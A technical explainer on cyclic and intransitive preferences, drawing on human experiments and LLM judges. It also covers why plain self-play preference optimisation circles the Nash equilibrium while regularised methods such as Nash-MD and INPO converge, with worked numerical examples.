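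A cycle doesn't always affect the equilibrium. In an example from Liu, Long and colleagues, three answers form a cycle, and a fourth is preferred to each of them 51–53% of the time. No reward function can match the preferences among the first three, but the equilibrium is to always give the fourth answer. Cycles also matter less when the margins are small. If three answers beat each other in a circle by 51 to 49, a model that always gives one of them has an exploitability of 0.01, which hardly anyone would notice.

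Cycles can come from one person choosing inconsistently, from consistent people who disagree, or from a judge that makes mistakes.

### One person's choices

The classic evidence on individuals comes from an experiment in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969), which used five gambles, a to e. Gamble a paid $5.00 with probability 7/24. Each later gamble had a prize 25 cents smaller and a probability 1/24 higher, so gamble e paid $4.00 with probability 11/24. The expected value rose from $1.46 for a to $1.83 for e. Participants saw the prizes as numbers but the probabilities only as slices of a disc, so small differences in probability were easy to ignore.

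Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and invited back the eight whose choices leaned towards a cycle. Each then chose between every pair of gambles 20 times over five weekly sessions. Six of the eight produced cycles, and Tversky judged five of these statistically significant. The first participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but e over a 85%. This person usually preferred the gamble with the bigger prize when the two were next to each other in the series, but the one with the better odds when choosing between a and e.

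In a second experiment, 15 students who had passed a similar screening chose between imaginary college applicants. Their choices cycled in 30.7% of triples, compared with the 19.9% that Tversky estimated noise alone would produce. None of the students realised that their preferences were cyclic. But Tversky picked both the people and the options to test whether reliable cycles can be produced at all, so these figures don't show how common cycles are.

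Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, doubt that the experiment showed cyclic preferences in the first place. They imagine an academic who always picks the nearest of three meeting places but teaches in a different building each day. Over a term, this person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each two thirds of the time, while having a perfectly orderly ranking every single day. A fairer test allows the ranking to vary. No one ranking can put x above y, y above z and z above x, so it agrees with at most two of the three, and any mixture of rankings must satisfy

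P(x ≻ y) + P(y ≻ z) + P(z ≻ x) ≤ 2

Only one of Tversky's eight participants broke this kind of limit by a statistically significant amount. Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using three sets of gambles. Two of the 54 datasets broke the limit significantly, both from the same student, and chance alone would produce two or three.

More recent work has revived the case for real cycles by using response times. People choose more slowly and make more errors when they are close to indifferent, so a cycle of only fast choices is hard to attribute to noise. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) applied this idea to two existing datasets of choices between lotteries. On average, participants' majority choices cycled in 20.6% of the possible cases in the first dataset and 15.4% in the second. Every choice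 was fast in 54% of the first dataset's cycles and 90% of the second's. The typical cycle resembles Tversky's, with people accepting a series of small trade-offs but rejecting the combined change. *Predictably intransitive preferences* (Butler and Pogrebna, 2018) found that a cycle can be the most common pattern of choices over lotteries designed to produce one.

So some individual cycles are probably genuine. Text answers also differ in several ways, such as accuracy, length and tone, and readers may well ignore small differences in one of them. Lottery experiments cannot show how often that leads to a cycle.

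### Consistent people who disagree

It makes no difference to the game whether one person's ranking changes or several people's rankings differ. The three raters from the first section, who rank the answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, produce the same two-thirds majorities as the academic with three classrooms. These majorities add up to exactly 2, the highest total that disagreement alone can produce.

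In the three-answer game the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.8 = 2.6. People with consistent rankings could not produce this sum, however they disagreed, so at least some of the people (or the judge) would need to have cyclic preferences themselves. When a cycle among three answers comes only from disagreement, at least one answer loses to its strongest rival by no more than two to one, so a model that always gives that answer has an exploitability of at most 1/6. Disagreement can produce more lopsided losses in longer cycles. If ten raters rank ten answers in the same circular order but each starts from a different answer, every answer loses to some other one 90% of the time.

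Liu, Long and colleagues study how likely a cycle is when m labellers independently rank n answers at random. They use the Luce model, in which each answer has a positive weight. A labeller picks a first answer with probability proportional to its weight, then picks each later one from the remaining answers in the same way. Equal weights make all rankings equally likely, an assumption social choice theorists call impartial culture.

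As long as there are at least three labellers and the weights stay within fixed bounds,

probability of a cycle ≥ 1 − c₁ e^(−c₂ n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. A cycle somewhere among the answers is therefore almost certain once n is large. A Condorcet winner also becomes unlikely, though more slowly. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its probability shrinks like n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉), where ⌈m/2⌉ is half of m, rounded up. With three labellers this is 1/√n, so four times as many answers roughly halve the chance of a Condorcet winner. With an even number of labellers it is 1/n, and larger odd numbers come closer and closer to that rate.

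Liu, Long and colleagues conclude that reward models will usually fail to capture human preferences. This goes further than the theorems do, because the theorems are about the majorities in a panel of labellers, and a panel can cycle when the population behind it does not. Under the Luce model, the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′ is

λ(y) / ( λ(y) + λ(y′) )

where λ is an answer's weight. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with score log λ. If the weights differ, the population has no cycles at all, and those in the panel come from asking few people about many answers. With three answers of weights 4, 2 and 1, a panel of three has a cycle 2.5% of the time, and the figure falls to zero as the panel grows. With equal weights a panel of three has a cycle 5.6% of the time. More labellers don't remove the problem in that case because the population is tied on every pair,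 so each majority is an accident of who was asked.

Real opinions are also correlated in ways that the Luce model leaves out. Correlation often prevents cycles. For example, nearly everyone prefers a fluent answer to gibberish. If answers differ only in length and each person prefers answers closer to their own ideal length, the answer closest to the median ideal beats all the others. But correlation can also create cycles that collecting more data won't remove, as when the population splits into three equal factions that rank the answers like the three raters above.

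Measurements of human preferences suggest that cycles are less common than they would be if people ranked items at random. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) asked two panels of five professional designers to compare images from four text-to-image models. For each of nine criteria, such as typography or colour harmony, a panel judged images for 80 prompts. For comparison, Zhu and colleagues drew random sets of four items and five raters from three older datasets.

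| What people judged | Share of cases with a majority cycle |
|---|---|
| AI-generated designs, by criterion | 6–15% |
| Sushi | 10.7% |
| Films | 14.6% |
| AI-generated images, for quality | 6.0% |
| (Five raters ranking at random) | 21.1% |

Four items contain four triples, and at most two of them can be cyclic. The share of cyclic triples is therefore a quarter to a half of the table's figures, or between 1.5% and 7.5%. The share of cases without a Condorcet winner is also lower than the table's figures, because one item may beat all three items in the cycle.

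Zhu and colleagues infer that the designers share a weak common order, with individual noise, and do not form factions. A common order fits the data well, although only four of the nine criteria had significantly fewer cycles than random ranking would produce. However, the evidence does not rule out factions. If a panel of five splits into two factions with opposite rankings, the larger faction wins every comparison, so no cycle forms.

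None of these datasets contains text. Many text preference datasets have only two answers per prompt, and two answers cannot form a cycle however much the raters disagree.

### Mistakes by a language-model judge

In many self-play runs the judge is a language model. Cycles in its preferences are easier to measure because it can compare as many answers as researchers want. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) used two older judges, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, to compare answers from sets of three models to the same instructions. The judges compared the answers in pairs, and the researchers averaged each verdict over both orders of presentation.

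GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were cyclic on 4.0% of instructions when the three models clearly differed in strength, and on 8.5% when all three were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts were cyclic on 21–23% of instructions, regardless of the gap in strength. Choosing the winner of each pair at random would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was close to chance.

Much of this cycling came from position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. On more than 96% of instructions, GPT-3.5-Turbo changed at least one of its three verdicts when the answers swapped places. Averaging over both orders, instead of choosing an order at random, reduced GPT-4-Turbo's cycles by 17–44%. It slightly increased GPT-3.5-Turbo's cycles, because it pushed many verdicts close to 50%, where tiny differences decide the winner. GPT-4-Turbo still produced some cycles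 when swapping the answers changed none of its verdicts. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but led to more cycles.

Xu and colleagues found no cycle among 20 models when they averaged over all instructions. This is more reassuring for leaderboards than for self-play, where the equilibrium has to hold on each prompt separately.

*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure, 67.96%, for the judge Qwen2.5-Max. This is not comparable with the 4–8.5% above, because it measures the share of answers that belong to some cyclic group, and it treats a verdict that changes with the order in which the two answers are shown as a tie that links them in both directions. If A beats B, and C ties with both, all three answers count as non-transitive although nothing has beaten A. Yu and colleagues also trained a judge on data from which they had removed the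 verdicts that caused cycles. Its non-transitivity fell from 64.3% to 50.5%, but its agreement with people rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

Factual questions show judge error most clearly, because the truth can't be cyclic. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, had seven open-weight models compare jokes, people in moral dilemmas, US cities by population and isotopes by half-life. They tested whether, when x usually beats y and y usually beats z, x's win rate against z is at least as high as both of those win rates. This condition is stricter than the absence of cycles, because it fails if x beats y 90% of the time, y beats z 90% of the time and x beats z only 60% of the time, which isn't a cycle. All the models broke it more than a single ordering with random noise would allow, even with the wording and order of the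 question held fixed.

Some errors were tied to specific items, and taking more samples from the same judge will not average them out. DeepSeek-R1 14B sometimes treated Denver, the 19th largest US city, as about the third largest and sometimes as the 41st. Triples that included Denver broke the condition 13.8% of the time, against an average of 5.7%.

### Do models that allow cycles predict choices better?

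If cycles were common and stable, a preference model that can represent them should predict new choices better than a reward model. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) proposes such a model, which gives each answer a vector instead of a number. In the simplest version the vector has two coordinates, (u, v), and the log-odds that y beats y′ are

u(y) · v(y′) − v(y) · u(y′)

Swapping the two answers flips the sign, as it should. If v is 1 for every answer, the expression reduces to u(y) − u(y′), which is the Bradley–Terry model. If v can vary, two coordinates are enough to fit any three-answer cycle exactly, including the one in the running example.

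The paper reports that this model predicts the preferred answer more accurately than a Bradley–Terry reward model on RewardBench, a standard test. But RewardBench mostly pairs one good answer with one bad answer to each prompt, so it has no cycles to detect. The gain more likely comes from the model's extra flexibility.

Chawla and colleagues tested this more directly by fitting up to five Bradley–Terry orderings at once, which together can produce a cycle, and then predicting held-out pairs. The mixture matched or beat a single ordering in most cases. The gains were largest for half-lives and moral dilemmas, and small or absent for city populations and jokes. The test used language models' choices, so it doesn't show whether the same holds for people.

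### Disagreement or noise?

Pairwise data can't fully show how often real preferences form cycles. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a 2026 survey, cites a proof that identifying the types of annotator behind a dataset requires rankings of three or more answers, not just comparisons of two. Chawla and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that each type follows a Bradley–Terry model, but they acknowledge that correlated noise could look much like several orderings.

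With that caveat, they find real disagreement in human answers to the Moral Machine, a large survey about whom a runaway car should spare. One ordering, which protects children and pregnant women, accounts for 59% of the choices. Another, which protects doctors and executives, accounts for 26%, and a third accounts for the remaining 15%. Disagreement of this kind need not lead to a cycle, because if each group followed its ordering without noise, the 59% would win every comparison.

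Noise could account for most of the cycling in the human data. In panels of five, between 1.5% and 7.5% of triples are cyclic, and a panel of three drawn from a population with no cycles can easily reach 2.5%. Error probably accounts for a larger share of the cycles in language-model judges, judging by how much their cycle rate varies with the strength of the judge, the order of the answers and how evenly matched the answers are. Human majorities may really cycle on a few per cent of triples, most plausibly on questions of taste or value with at least three sizeable camps, but no measurement on text answers has confirmed this.

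Cycles therefore shouldn't be the main argument for the equilibrium, since it is consistent with majorities and guarantees average utility with or without them. Cycles still matter for training because the algorithm uses the judge's preferences, which can be cyclic even when people's are not.

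## Why does plain self-play circle instead of settling?

When the judge's preferences form a cycle, the equilibrium is a mix of answers, and training has to find the right proportions. The simplest form of self-play fails to find them because each round moves the model towards whatever beats the answer it currently gives most often. Another answer soon becomes the most common, and later rounds move the model towards whatever beats that one.

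### The update

Let π be the current policy and π⁺ the policy after one more round. The idealised update from the first section, with its scaling factor Z written out, is:

π⁺(y) = π(y) · exp( η · P(y ≻ π) ) / Z

Z is the sum of π(y) · exp( η · P(y ≻ π) ) over all answers. Game theorists call this update rule the multiplicative-weights update. As Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024) note in *Direct Nash Optimization*, π⁺ is the policy that maximises its win rate against π minus 1/η times its KL divergence from π. Each round is therefore a small RLHF problem in which the reward is the win rate against the previous model, and that model is also the reference.

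With three answers, Z is easy to compute. A language model has far too many possible answers for that, so the practical methods work with the logarithm of the update:

log( π⁺(y) / π(y) ) = η · P(y ≻ π) − log Z

They train the network to bring the left side, the log-ratio of y, close to the right side on sampled answers. They differ mainly in how they handle Z.

Identity preference optimization (IPO), which Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023, eliminates Z by using only differences between log-ratios. For each pair of answers sampled from the current model, it subtracts the loser's log-ratio from the winner's and penalises the squared distance between the result and η/2. If y beats y′ with probability P, the target for y's log-ratio minus that of y′ is η/2 with probability P and −η/2 otherwise, which averages η(P − 1/2). When preferences form a cycle, no set of log-ratios can match this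 average for every pair. The least-squares compromise gives each answer a log-ratio of η times its average win rate, plus a constant that is the same for all answers, which is exactly the update above. Liu and colleagues use this to show that iterative IPO, which repeats the procedure with fresh samples each round, is the multiplicative-weights update up to sampling error.

*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduces SPPO, which keeps Z but replaces log Z with the constant η/2. SPPO is a separate method from Swamy and colleagues' SPO, but it also computes each answer's win rate from comparisons with the model's other answers. The loss pulls the answer's log-ratio towards η(win rate − 1/2), so an answer that wins half its comparisons should keep its probability. Wu and colleagues prefer this to a loss on differences because a difference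 can grow while the winner's own probability stays the same. Replacing log Z makes SPPO an approximation of the update, but a close one for small steps, because log Z is always within η²/8 of η/2.

Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) has a theoretical and a practical form. The theoretical form also works with differences, but it uses a cross-entropy loss whose minimum is again the exact update. The practical form replaces this loss with the DPO loss and trains on pairs of answers that the judge rates far apart, which makes it a version of DPO repeated over several rounds.

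### One step, then thirty-four

In the three-answer game, this example starts from the policy (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), the starting point of Liu and colleagues' simulations. The win rate of a against this policy is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.39. With η = 1, one update goes as follows.

| | Old share | Win rate | Old share × exp(win rate) | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 20% | 0.39 | 0.295 | 17.8% |
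| b | 50% | 0.46 | 0.792 | 47.8% |
| c | 30% | 0.64 | 0.569 | 34.3% |

The fourth column sums to Z = 1.656. Answer c gains because it beats b, which has half of the total probability. The KL divergence of the equilibrium π⋆ from the policy, KL(π⋆, π), rises from about 0.122 to 0.127, so the policy as a whole has moved away from the equilibrium.

Further rounds make it worse.

| Round | a | b | c | KL(π⋆, π) | Exploitability |
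|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0% | 0.12 | 0.140 |
| 10 | 22.8% | 12.5% | 64.7% | 0.17 | 0.144 |
| 22 | 69.7% | 13.4% | 16.9% | 0.24 | 0.211 |
| 34 | 13.7% | 66.6% | 19.7% | 0.33 | 0.225 |

The policy's favourite changes from b to c, then to a, then back to b, and a full cycle takes about 34 rounds. Exploitability dips whenever the policy passes from one favourite to the next, but the low points rise, from about 0.07 in round 6 to 0.09 in round 17 and 0.12 in round 29.

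Rosset and colleagues prove that an exact update always beats its predecessor, by a margin of at least 1/η times the KL divergence between the two. In this run, the first update wins 50.9% of the time against the starting policy, and all 34 policies beat their predecessors. Yet the last one wins only 48.6% of the time against the starting policy. A developer who compared each model only with the one before it would mistakenly see steady progress.

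### Why the distance always grows

None of this depends on the starting point or the numbers in the game. Suppose the equilibrium gives every answer positive probability. Substituting the update into the definition of the KL divergence gives the change in one round:

KL(π⋆, π⁺) − KL(π⋆, π) = log Z − η · P(π⋆ ≻ π)

Every answer with positive probability at equilibrium scores exactly one half against π⋆, as the first section showed. Here that means every answer there is, so P(π⋆ ≻ π) is one half whatever π may be. Z is the average of exp(η × win rate) when the answer comes from π, so the change is

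log E[ exp(η × win rate) ] − η/2

By Jensen's inequality, the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. The average win rate of π against itself is one half, so the first term is at least η/2 and the change is never negative. It is zero only if all the answers π gives have the same win rate against π. For a policy that gives every answer some probability, this happens only at an equilibrium, so any other such policy moves away from equilibrium.

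For small steps, the increase is about η²/2 times the variance of the win rates. In the first round above, the variance is 0.0091 and the increase is 0.0046. Halving η cuts the increase per round to a quarter, but a lap then takes twice as many rounds, so the drift per lap only halves. With infinitely small steps, the distance would stay constant and the policy would follow a closed loop. Any finite step follows the tangent and lands outside the loop.

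*Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2018) introduced this way of using the KL divergence and concluded that play moves away from the equilibrium and towards the boundary, where some answers have almost no probability. *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* (Cheung, 2018) independently proved that this happens with any constant step size. Researchers had expected the update to behave like its continuous-time version, which keeps returning close to its starting point. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) finds that players who see only sampled moves and learn at a fixed rate also end up near the boundary.

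Being near the boundary causes an extra problem in language-model training. An answer that the model almost never produces almost never enters a comparison, so the data can't raise its probability when the cycle would otherwise favor it again.

### Why the average still gets there

Because the policy circles the equilibrium, its average over one cycle should be close to the equilibrium. In the example, the average of the policies from rounds 0 to 33 is (0.383, 0.271, 0.346), close to the equilibrium of (0.364, 0.273, 0.364). The average policy has an exploitability of 0.015, compared with 0.225 for the policy in round 34.

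The proof adds up the log form of the update over T rounds. Write π₁ for the starting policy and π̄ for the average of the T policies that served as opponents. The win rates of y against those policies add up to T times its win rate against π̄, so

log( π_final(y) / π₁(y) ) = η · T · P(y ≻ π̄) − (the sum of log Z over the T rounds)

No probability exceeds one, so the left side is at most log(1/π₁(y)). Each log Z is at most η/2 + η²/8. Rearranging gives, for every answer y,

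P(y ≻ π̄) − 1/2 ≤ log(1/π₁(y)) / (ηT) + η/8

For any policy, at least one of its strongest rivals always gives a single answer, so the largest value of the right side over all answers bounds the exploitability of the average. Raising η shrinks the first term but increases the second. If the run starts with n equally likely answers, the bound is smallest at η = √(8 log n / T), where it equals √(log n / (2T)). This is the O(1/√T) rate quoted in the papers, under which four times as many rounds halve the bound. With three answers, the bound is 0.074 after 100 rounds and 0.0074 after 10,000.

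In online learning terms, the update has no regret, meaning that its regret per round goes to zero. Regret is the total amount by which the best fixed answer in hindsight would have outscored the policies actually played. Freund and Schapire established the link between no-regret learning and games in 1999. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026), which extends the same dynamics to many agents, cites their result alongside Bailey and Piliouras's and states its own rule for the time average because the last policy diverges.

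Summing the update over rounds shows that the current policy is always proportional to π₁(y) · exp( η · T · P(y ≻ π̄) ), so it is a softened best reply to the average of all past policies. As η grows, it approaches an exact best reply, which is fictitious play. By Robinson's theorem, the average policy in fictitious play also converges to equilibrium. But fictitious play does not guarantee vanishing average regret against every opponent, because one that does not follow the same update can exploit its abrupt switches. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) proves that the total regret of fictitious play in self-play grows only like √T in a family of weighted rock-paper-scissors games. The three-answer game belongs to this family, so the average policy approaches its equilibrium at a rate of 1/√T.

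The original guarantees for these methods all concern the average policy. Swamy and colleagues prove that when any no-regret algorithm plays against itself, the exploitability of its average policy shrinks as fast as its regret per round. Wu and colleagues prove an O(1/√T) rate for the average of SPPO's policies, assuming that the network can represent each exact update and that η shrinks like 1/√T. Their theorem uses the true log Z, whereas the method they run replaces it with the constant η/2. DNO's theoretical algorithm returns the uniform mixture of all its policies and relies on Swamy and colleagues' argument for its convergence.

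For a language model, this rate can be slow. Suppose the starting model gives some strong rival answer a probability of e^(−100), which is not unusual for a specific text of about a hundred words. Bringing the bound down to 0.05 then takes 20,000 rounds. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) reports that Rosset and colleagues' largest run had six. The bound is pessimistic because it treats every text as unrelated to every other, while a network that learns to produce one answer also learns to produce similar ones. Still, the bound gives no assurance about runs of only six rounds.

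### The price of an average

Serving the average policy means keeping every past model ready to use. An 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 42 rounds, as many as Liu and colleagues ran with a smaller model, would require about 670 gigabytes. Liu and colleagues knew of nobody who had served the average policy this way.

Swamy and colleagues observe that a single policy with the averaged probabilities can replace a mixture of policies, as long as the set of allowed policies contains all such averages. Policies written as a table of three probabilities meet this condition, but the policies that one network can represent generally don't. Averaging the parameters of two networks also doesn't average the probabilities of their answers, so Munos and colleagues' running average of parameters only approximates an average of the policies.

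The practical versions of SPO and DNO return the single checkpoint that scores best on validation data instead of the full mixture. Rosset and colleagues call deploying the mixture unrealistic, and argue that monotonic improvement and validation make up for not using it. But the 34 rounds above show that in a cycle, improving on the previous model may bring little overall progress. Validation helps more, provided the test includes strong rivals. In the example it could select round 6, which has an exploitability of 0.07, but the average's exploitability is nearly five times lower. Tsai and colleagues, who rebuilt the practical version of DNO, say it doesn't inherit the theoretical guarantees.

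The other solution is to change the update so that the current policy converges. For example, *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves convergence for an "optimistic" variant when some equilibrium gives every answer positive probability.

### The methods in simulation

Liu and colleagues ran the methods on the three-answer game with η = 0.3. With exact win rates, the multiplicative-weights update spiralled away from the equilibrium. In a second set of runs, the methods could only query the judge about sampled answers, as in real training, but had plenty of samples per round. Iterative IPO and SPPO both cycled in the same way. The SPPO result suggests that replacing log Z with η/2 makes little difference in this game.

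Iterative DPO swung more widely, jumping between policies that each gave a single answer almost every time. Liu and colleagues suggest that each round makes the policy nearly deterministic, that the next round's comparisons favour a different answer, and that the model then switches to that answer. DPO's large steps probably contribute. Suppose almost all the probability is on b and c. An exact IPO update raises the log-odds of c over b by η × 0.4 = 0.12. The DPO loss targets the log-odds of the preference, so its update raises the log-odds of c over b by η × log 9 ≈ 0.66, more than five times as much.

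These simulations use a far smaller η than language-model training does. Liu and colleagues set 1/η to 0.002 for iterative IPO in their language-model runs, so η is 500. With η that large, one exact update from (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) would put practically all the probability on c. Real training takes a limited number of gradient steps and probably stops far short of the exact update, so neither the theory's small steps nor this jump describes it well.

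In Swamy and colleagues' experiments, training circled and matched the equilibrium only on average. They trained a simulated four-legged robot with a judge under which every direction of travel lost to those in the 45-degree slice just ahead of it. At equilibrium, the robot would head in all directions equally often. During training it swept out full circles, so it covered the directions evenly on average. But at any moment it favoured a particular direction, and a rival that went slightly further round would have beaten it.

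### When one answer beats all the others

The divergence proof requires an equilibrium that gives every answer positive probability. With a Condorcet winner, the equilibrium puts all its probability on that answer, so the proof doesn't apply.

Self-play cannot circle when there are only two answers. Each round raises the log-odds of the stronger answer by the same amount, η times the amount by which its win rate exceeds 50%. At η = 1, an answer that wins 90% of the time goes from a probability of 50% to 99% in 12 rounds, while one that wins 51% of the time takes about 460. The current model therefore approaches the equilibrium without averaging across rounds.

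With more answers, Swamy and colleagues prove that the exploitability of the average falls roughly like 1/T instead of 1/√T if the winner beats every other answer by a larger margin than any of the others beat each other. A Condorcet winner with a narrow lead can fail this condition, and then the step size matters. For example, suppose the three-answer game gains a fourth answer, d, that beats each of the others 51% of the time. If d is still rare and the rest of the policy is split 20 : 50 : 30 as before, one update at η = 1 raises d's share by about 0.5% of its value. At η = 3, the same update lowers it by 1.3%, because the answers that beat the current favourite gain so much that d, which wins only slightly against everything, falls behind. With small enough steps, d eventually takes over.

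Most prompts with a cycle fall between these cases, since the cycle involves a few good answers among a vast number of bad ones. The formula for the change in KL(π⋆, π) still holds, but P(π⋆ ≻ π) is above one half while the model still gives bad answers. Suppose 90% of a policy's answers are gibberish that always loses to the rest, and the other 10% already follow the equilibrium proportions. One update at η = 1 then reduces the KL divergence by about 0.44, nearly a hundred times the increase in the first round of the example. The circling shows only after most of the bad answers are gone, and a run that stops after a few rounds may never reach that stage.

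## Which methods provably settle, and on which equilibrium?

Researchers have found two ways to stop the circling. One keeps the KL penalty from the first section, which changes the game so that simple updates settle on the regularised equilibrium. The other changes the update so that the model approaches the original equilibrium. The penalty weakens the 50% guarantee, and several of the theorems about the original equilibrium need an assumption that fails on most prompts.

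All the results below are for exact updates: the policy is a table of probabilities, and the algorithm knows every win rate.

### A penalty leaves only one equilibrium

The original game can have many equilibria. For example, if a judge treats two paraphrases of the best answer identically, a model can split its probability between them in any proportion and still be at equilibrium. With the penalty, only one split is an equilibrium.

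The formula behind DPO shows what the penalised equilibrium looks like. For a fixed reward r and penalty strength τ, the best policy is proportional to μ(y) · exp(r(y)/τ). In the regularised game, the reward of an answer is its win rate against the opponent, and at equilibrium the opponent is the policy itself. So

π⋆_τ(y) = μ(y) · exp( P(y ≻ π⋆_τ) / τ ) / Z

where Z again makes the probabilities sum to one. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies this policy as a quantal response equilibrium, a concept that McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995 for players who choose better options more often than worse ones but don't always choose the best.

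A short calculation shows why two different policies cannot both satisfy the formula. Suppose π and π′ do. Take logarithms, subtract one equation from the other, and average the result over π and then over π′. The difference between the two averages is

KL(π, π′) + KL(π′, π) = (1/τ) · [ P(π ≻ π) + P(π′ ≻ π′) − P(π ≻ π′) − P(π′ ≻ π) ]

The bracket is 1/2 + 1/2 − 1 = 0. Both divergences must therefore be zero, so the policies are equal.

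The formula also limits how far the equilibrium can be from the reference μ. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so no answer's probability can change by more than a factor of e^(1/τ), or about 22,000 at τ = 0.1. Every answer that μ can produce keeps some probability, including answers that lose to everything else.

One way to look for the equilibrium is to put the current policy into the right-hand side, take the result as the new policy, and repeat. In the three-answer game, this works at τ = 0.5, but at τ = 0.1 the policy overshoots the equilibrium and moves away from it. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) proves that this method converges geometrically when a norm of the preference function is below one. Otherwise, each update also has to stay close to the current policy.

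### Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues' method, Nash-MD, does this in three steps. (MD stands for mirror descent, the family of algorithms to which the multiplicative-weights update belongs.)

1. Blend the current policy with the reference: π_mix(y) ∝ π(y)^(1−ητ) · μ(y)^(ητ).
2. Find each answer's win rate against the blend, P(y ≻ π_mix).
3. Update from the blend: π⁺(y) ∝ π_mix(y) · exp( η · P(y ≻ π_mix) ).

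The blend is the opponent from the first section with β = ητ. Without it, the method would be the plain update.

With τ = 0.1, η = 1 and the reference (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), the first blend changes nothing because training starts at the reference, and the first update gives (17.8%, 47.8%, 34.3%), as before. In the second round, the blend pulls the policy back to (18.0%, 48.1%, 33.9%), and the update then gives (16.4%, 44.9%, 38.7%), compared with (16.2%, 44.5%, 39.2%) for the plain update. The pull is weak near the reference and gets stronger as the policy moves away.

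Munos and colleagues prove that each update satisfies

KL(π⋆_τ, π⁺) ≤ (1 − ητ) · KL(π⋆_τ, π) + 2η²

The factor 1 − ητ is the pull towards the equilibrium, and 2η² is the most that one update can overshoot. With a fixed step size, the bound stops improving at 2η/τ. A fixed step also leaves a small bias, because the method scores answers against the blend and the equilibrium formula scores them against the policy itself. Munos and colleagues therefore shrink the steps, setting η = 2/(τ(t + 2)) in round t, and obtain

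KL(π⋆_τ, π_T) ≤ 8 / ( τ² (T + 1) )

This guarantee applies to the last iterate. At τ = 0.1, the bound falls to 0.1 after about 8,000 updates, and it doesn't include the number of possible answers. Munos and colleagues point out that, by contrast, the guarantee Shani and colleagues proved for a closely related method depends on the smallest positive probability in μ, which is extremely small for text.

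### INPO and the geometric rate

Sampling from a blend of two language models is awkward. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, avoid it by scoring answers against the current policy. Their method, INPO, uses the update

π⁺(y) ∝ π(y)^(1−ητ) · μ(y)^(ητ) · exp( η · P(y ≻ π) )

This is mirror descent applied to the regularised game. To avoid computing the scaling factor, INPO works with pairs of answers, as IPO does. For answers y and y′, define

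h(y, y′) = log( π⁺(y)/π⁺(y′) ) − ητ · log( μ(y)/μ(y′) ) − (1 − ητ) · log( π(y)/π(y′) )

In an exact update, h(y, y′) equals η times the difference between the two answers' win rates against π. Estimating those win rates would take many comparisons per answer. INPO instead samples two answers from the current model, asks the judge for one verdict, and minimises

( h(winner, loser) − η/2 )²

Zhang and colleagues prove that the exact update is the only minimum of this loss, averaged over all pairs and verdicts. The proof requires both answers to come from the current model. Setting τ to zero removes the pull towards μ and gives iterative IPO, which cycles instead of settling.

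Zhang and colleagues also prove last-iterate convergence. With the same shrinking steps as Nash-MD, the bound is 32C²/(τ²(T + 1)), where C is the larger of 1 and Bτ, and B is an assumed limit on |log(π(y)/μ(y))| throughout the run. This assumption is not guaranteed to hold for a trained network, but it always holds for exact updates that start at μ. In that case, each update multiplies the existing log-ratios by 1 − ητ and adds at most η to the gap between the largest and the smallest, so the gap never exceeds 1/τ and C is 1.

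Liu and colleagues give a much better rate for the same update with a fixed step size. If η is at most τ/(τ² + 0.5), then after k updates

KL(π⋆_τ, π_k) ≤ (1 − ητ/2)^k · KL(π⋆_τ, μ)

Papers on optimisation call this a linear rate, although the error falls geometrically. As the previous section shows, circling pushes the policy outwards by an amount proportional to η², and the penalty pulls it back by an amount proportional to ητ, so η has to be small compared with τ.

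At τ = 0.1, the largest allowed step is about 0.196, and 234 updates cut the divergence tenfold. The starting divergence, KL(π⋆_τ, μ), is at most 1/(2τ), or 5, because the equilibrium policy does at least as well against itself, penalty included, as μ does against it. Going from 5 to 0.1 takes about 400 updates, compared with Nash-MD's 8,000.

Two policies with a divergence of 0.1 can still differ by up to 22 percentage points in their win rates against a rival. Guaranteeing a difference of at most one point requires a divergence of 0.0002. The Nash-MD bound reaches that level after four million updates, and the geometric bound after about 1,030.

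### What the penalty costs

The table shows the regularised equilibrium of the three-answer game for the reference (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), and how often the strongest rival beats it.

| Penalty strength | a | b | c | Strongest rival wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Reference model) | 20% | 50% | 30% | 64% |
| τ = 0.5 | 18% | 43% | 39% | 62% |
| τ = 0.1 | 27.5% | 28% | 44.5% | 53% |
| τ = 0.01 | 36% | 27% | 37% | 50.5% |
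| τ = 0 | 36% | 27% | 36% | 50% |

At τ = 0.5, a method can converge perfectly yet improve the worst case by only two points. At τ = 0.1, most of the loss is gone. In Liu and colleagues' simulations of this game, INPO settled at a point a constant distance from the original equilibrium, as the theory predicts.

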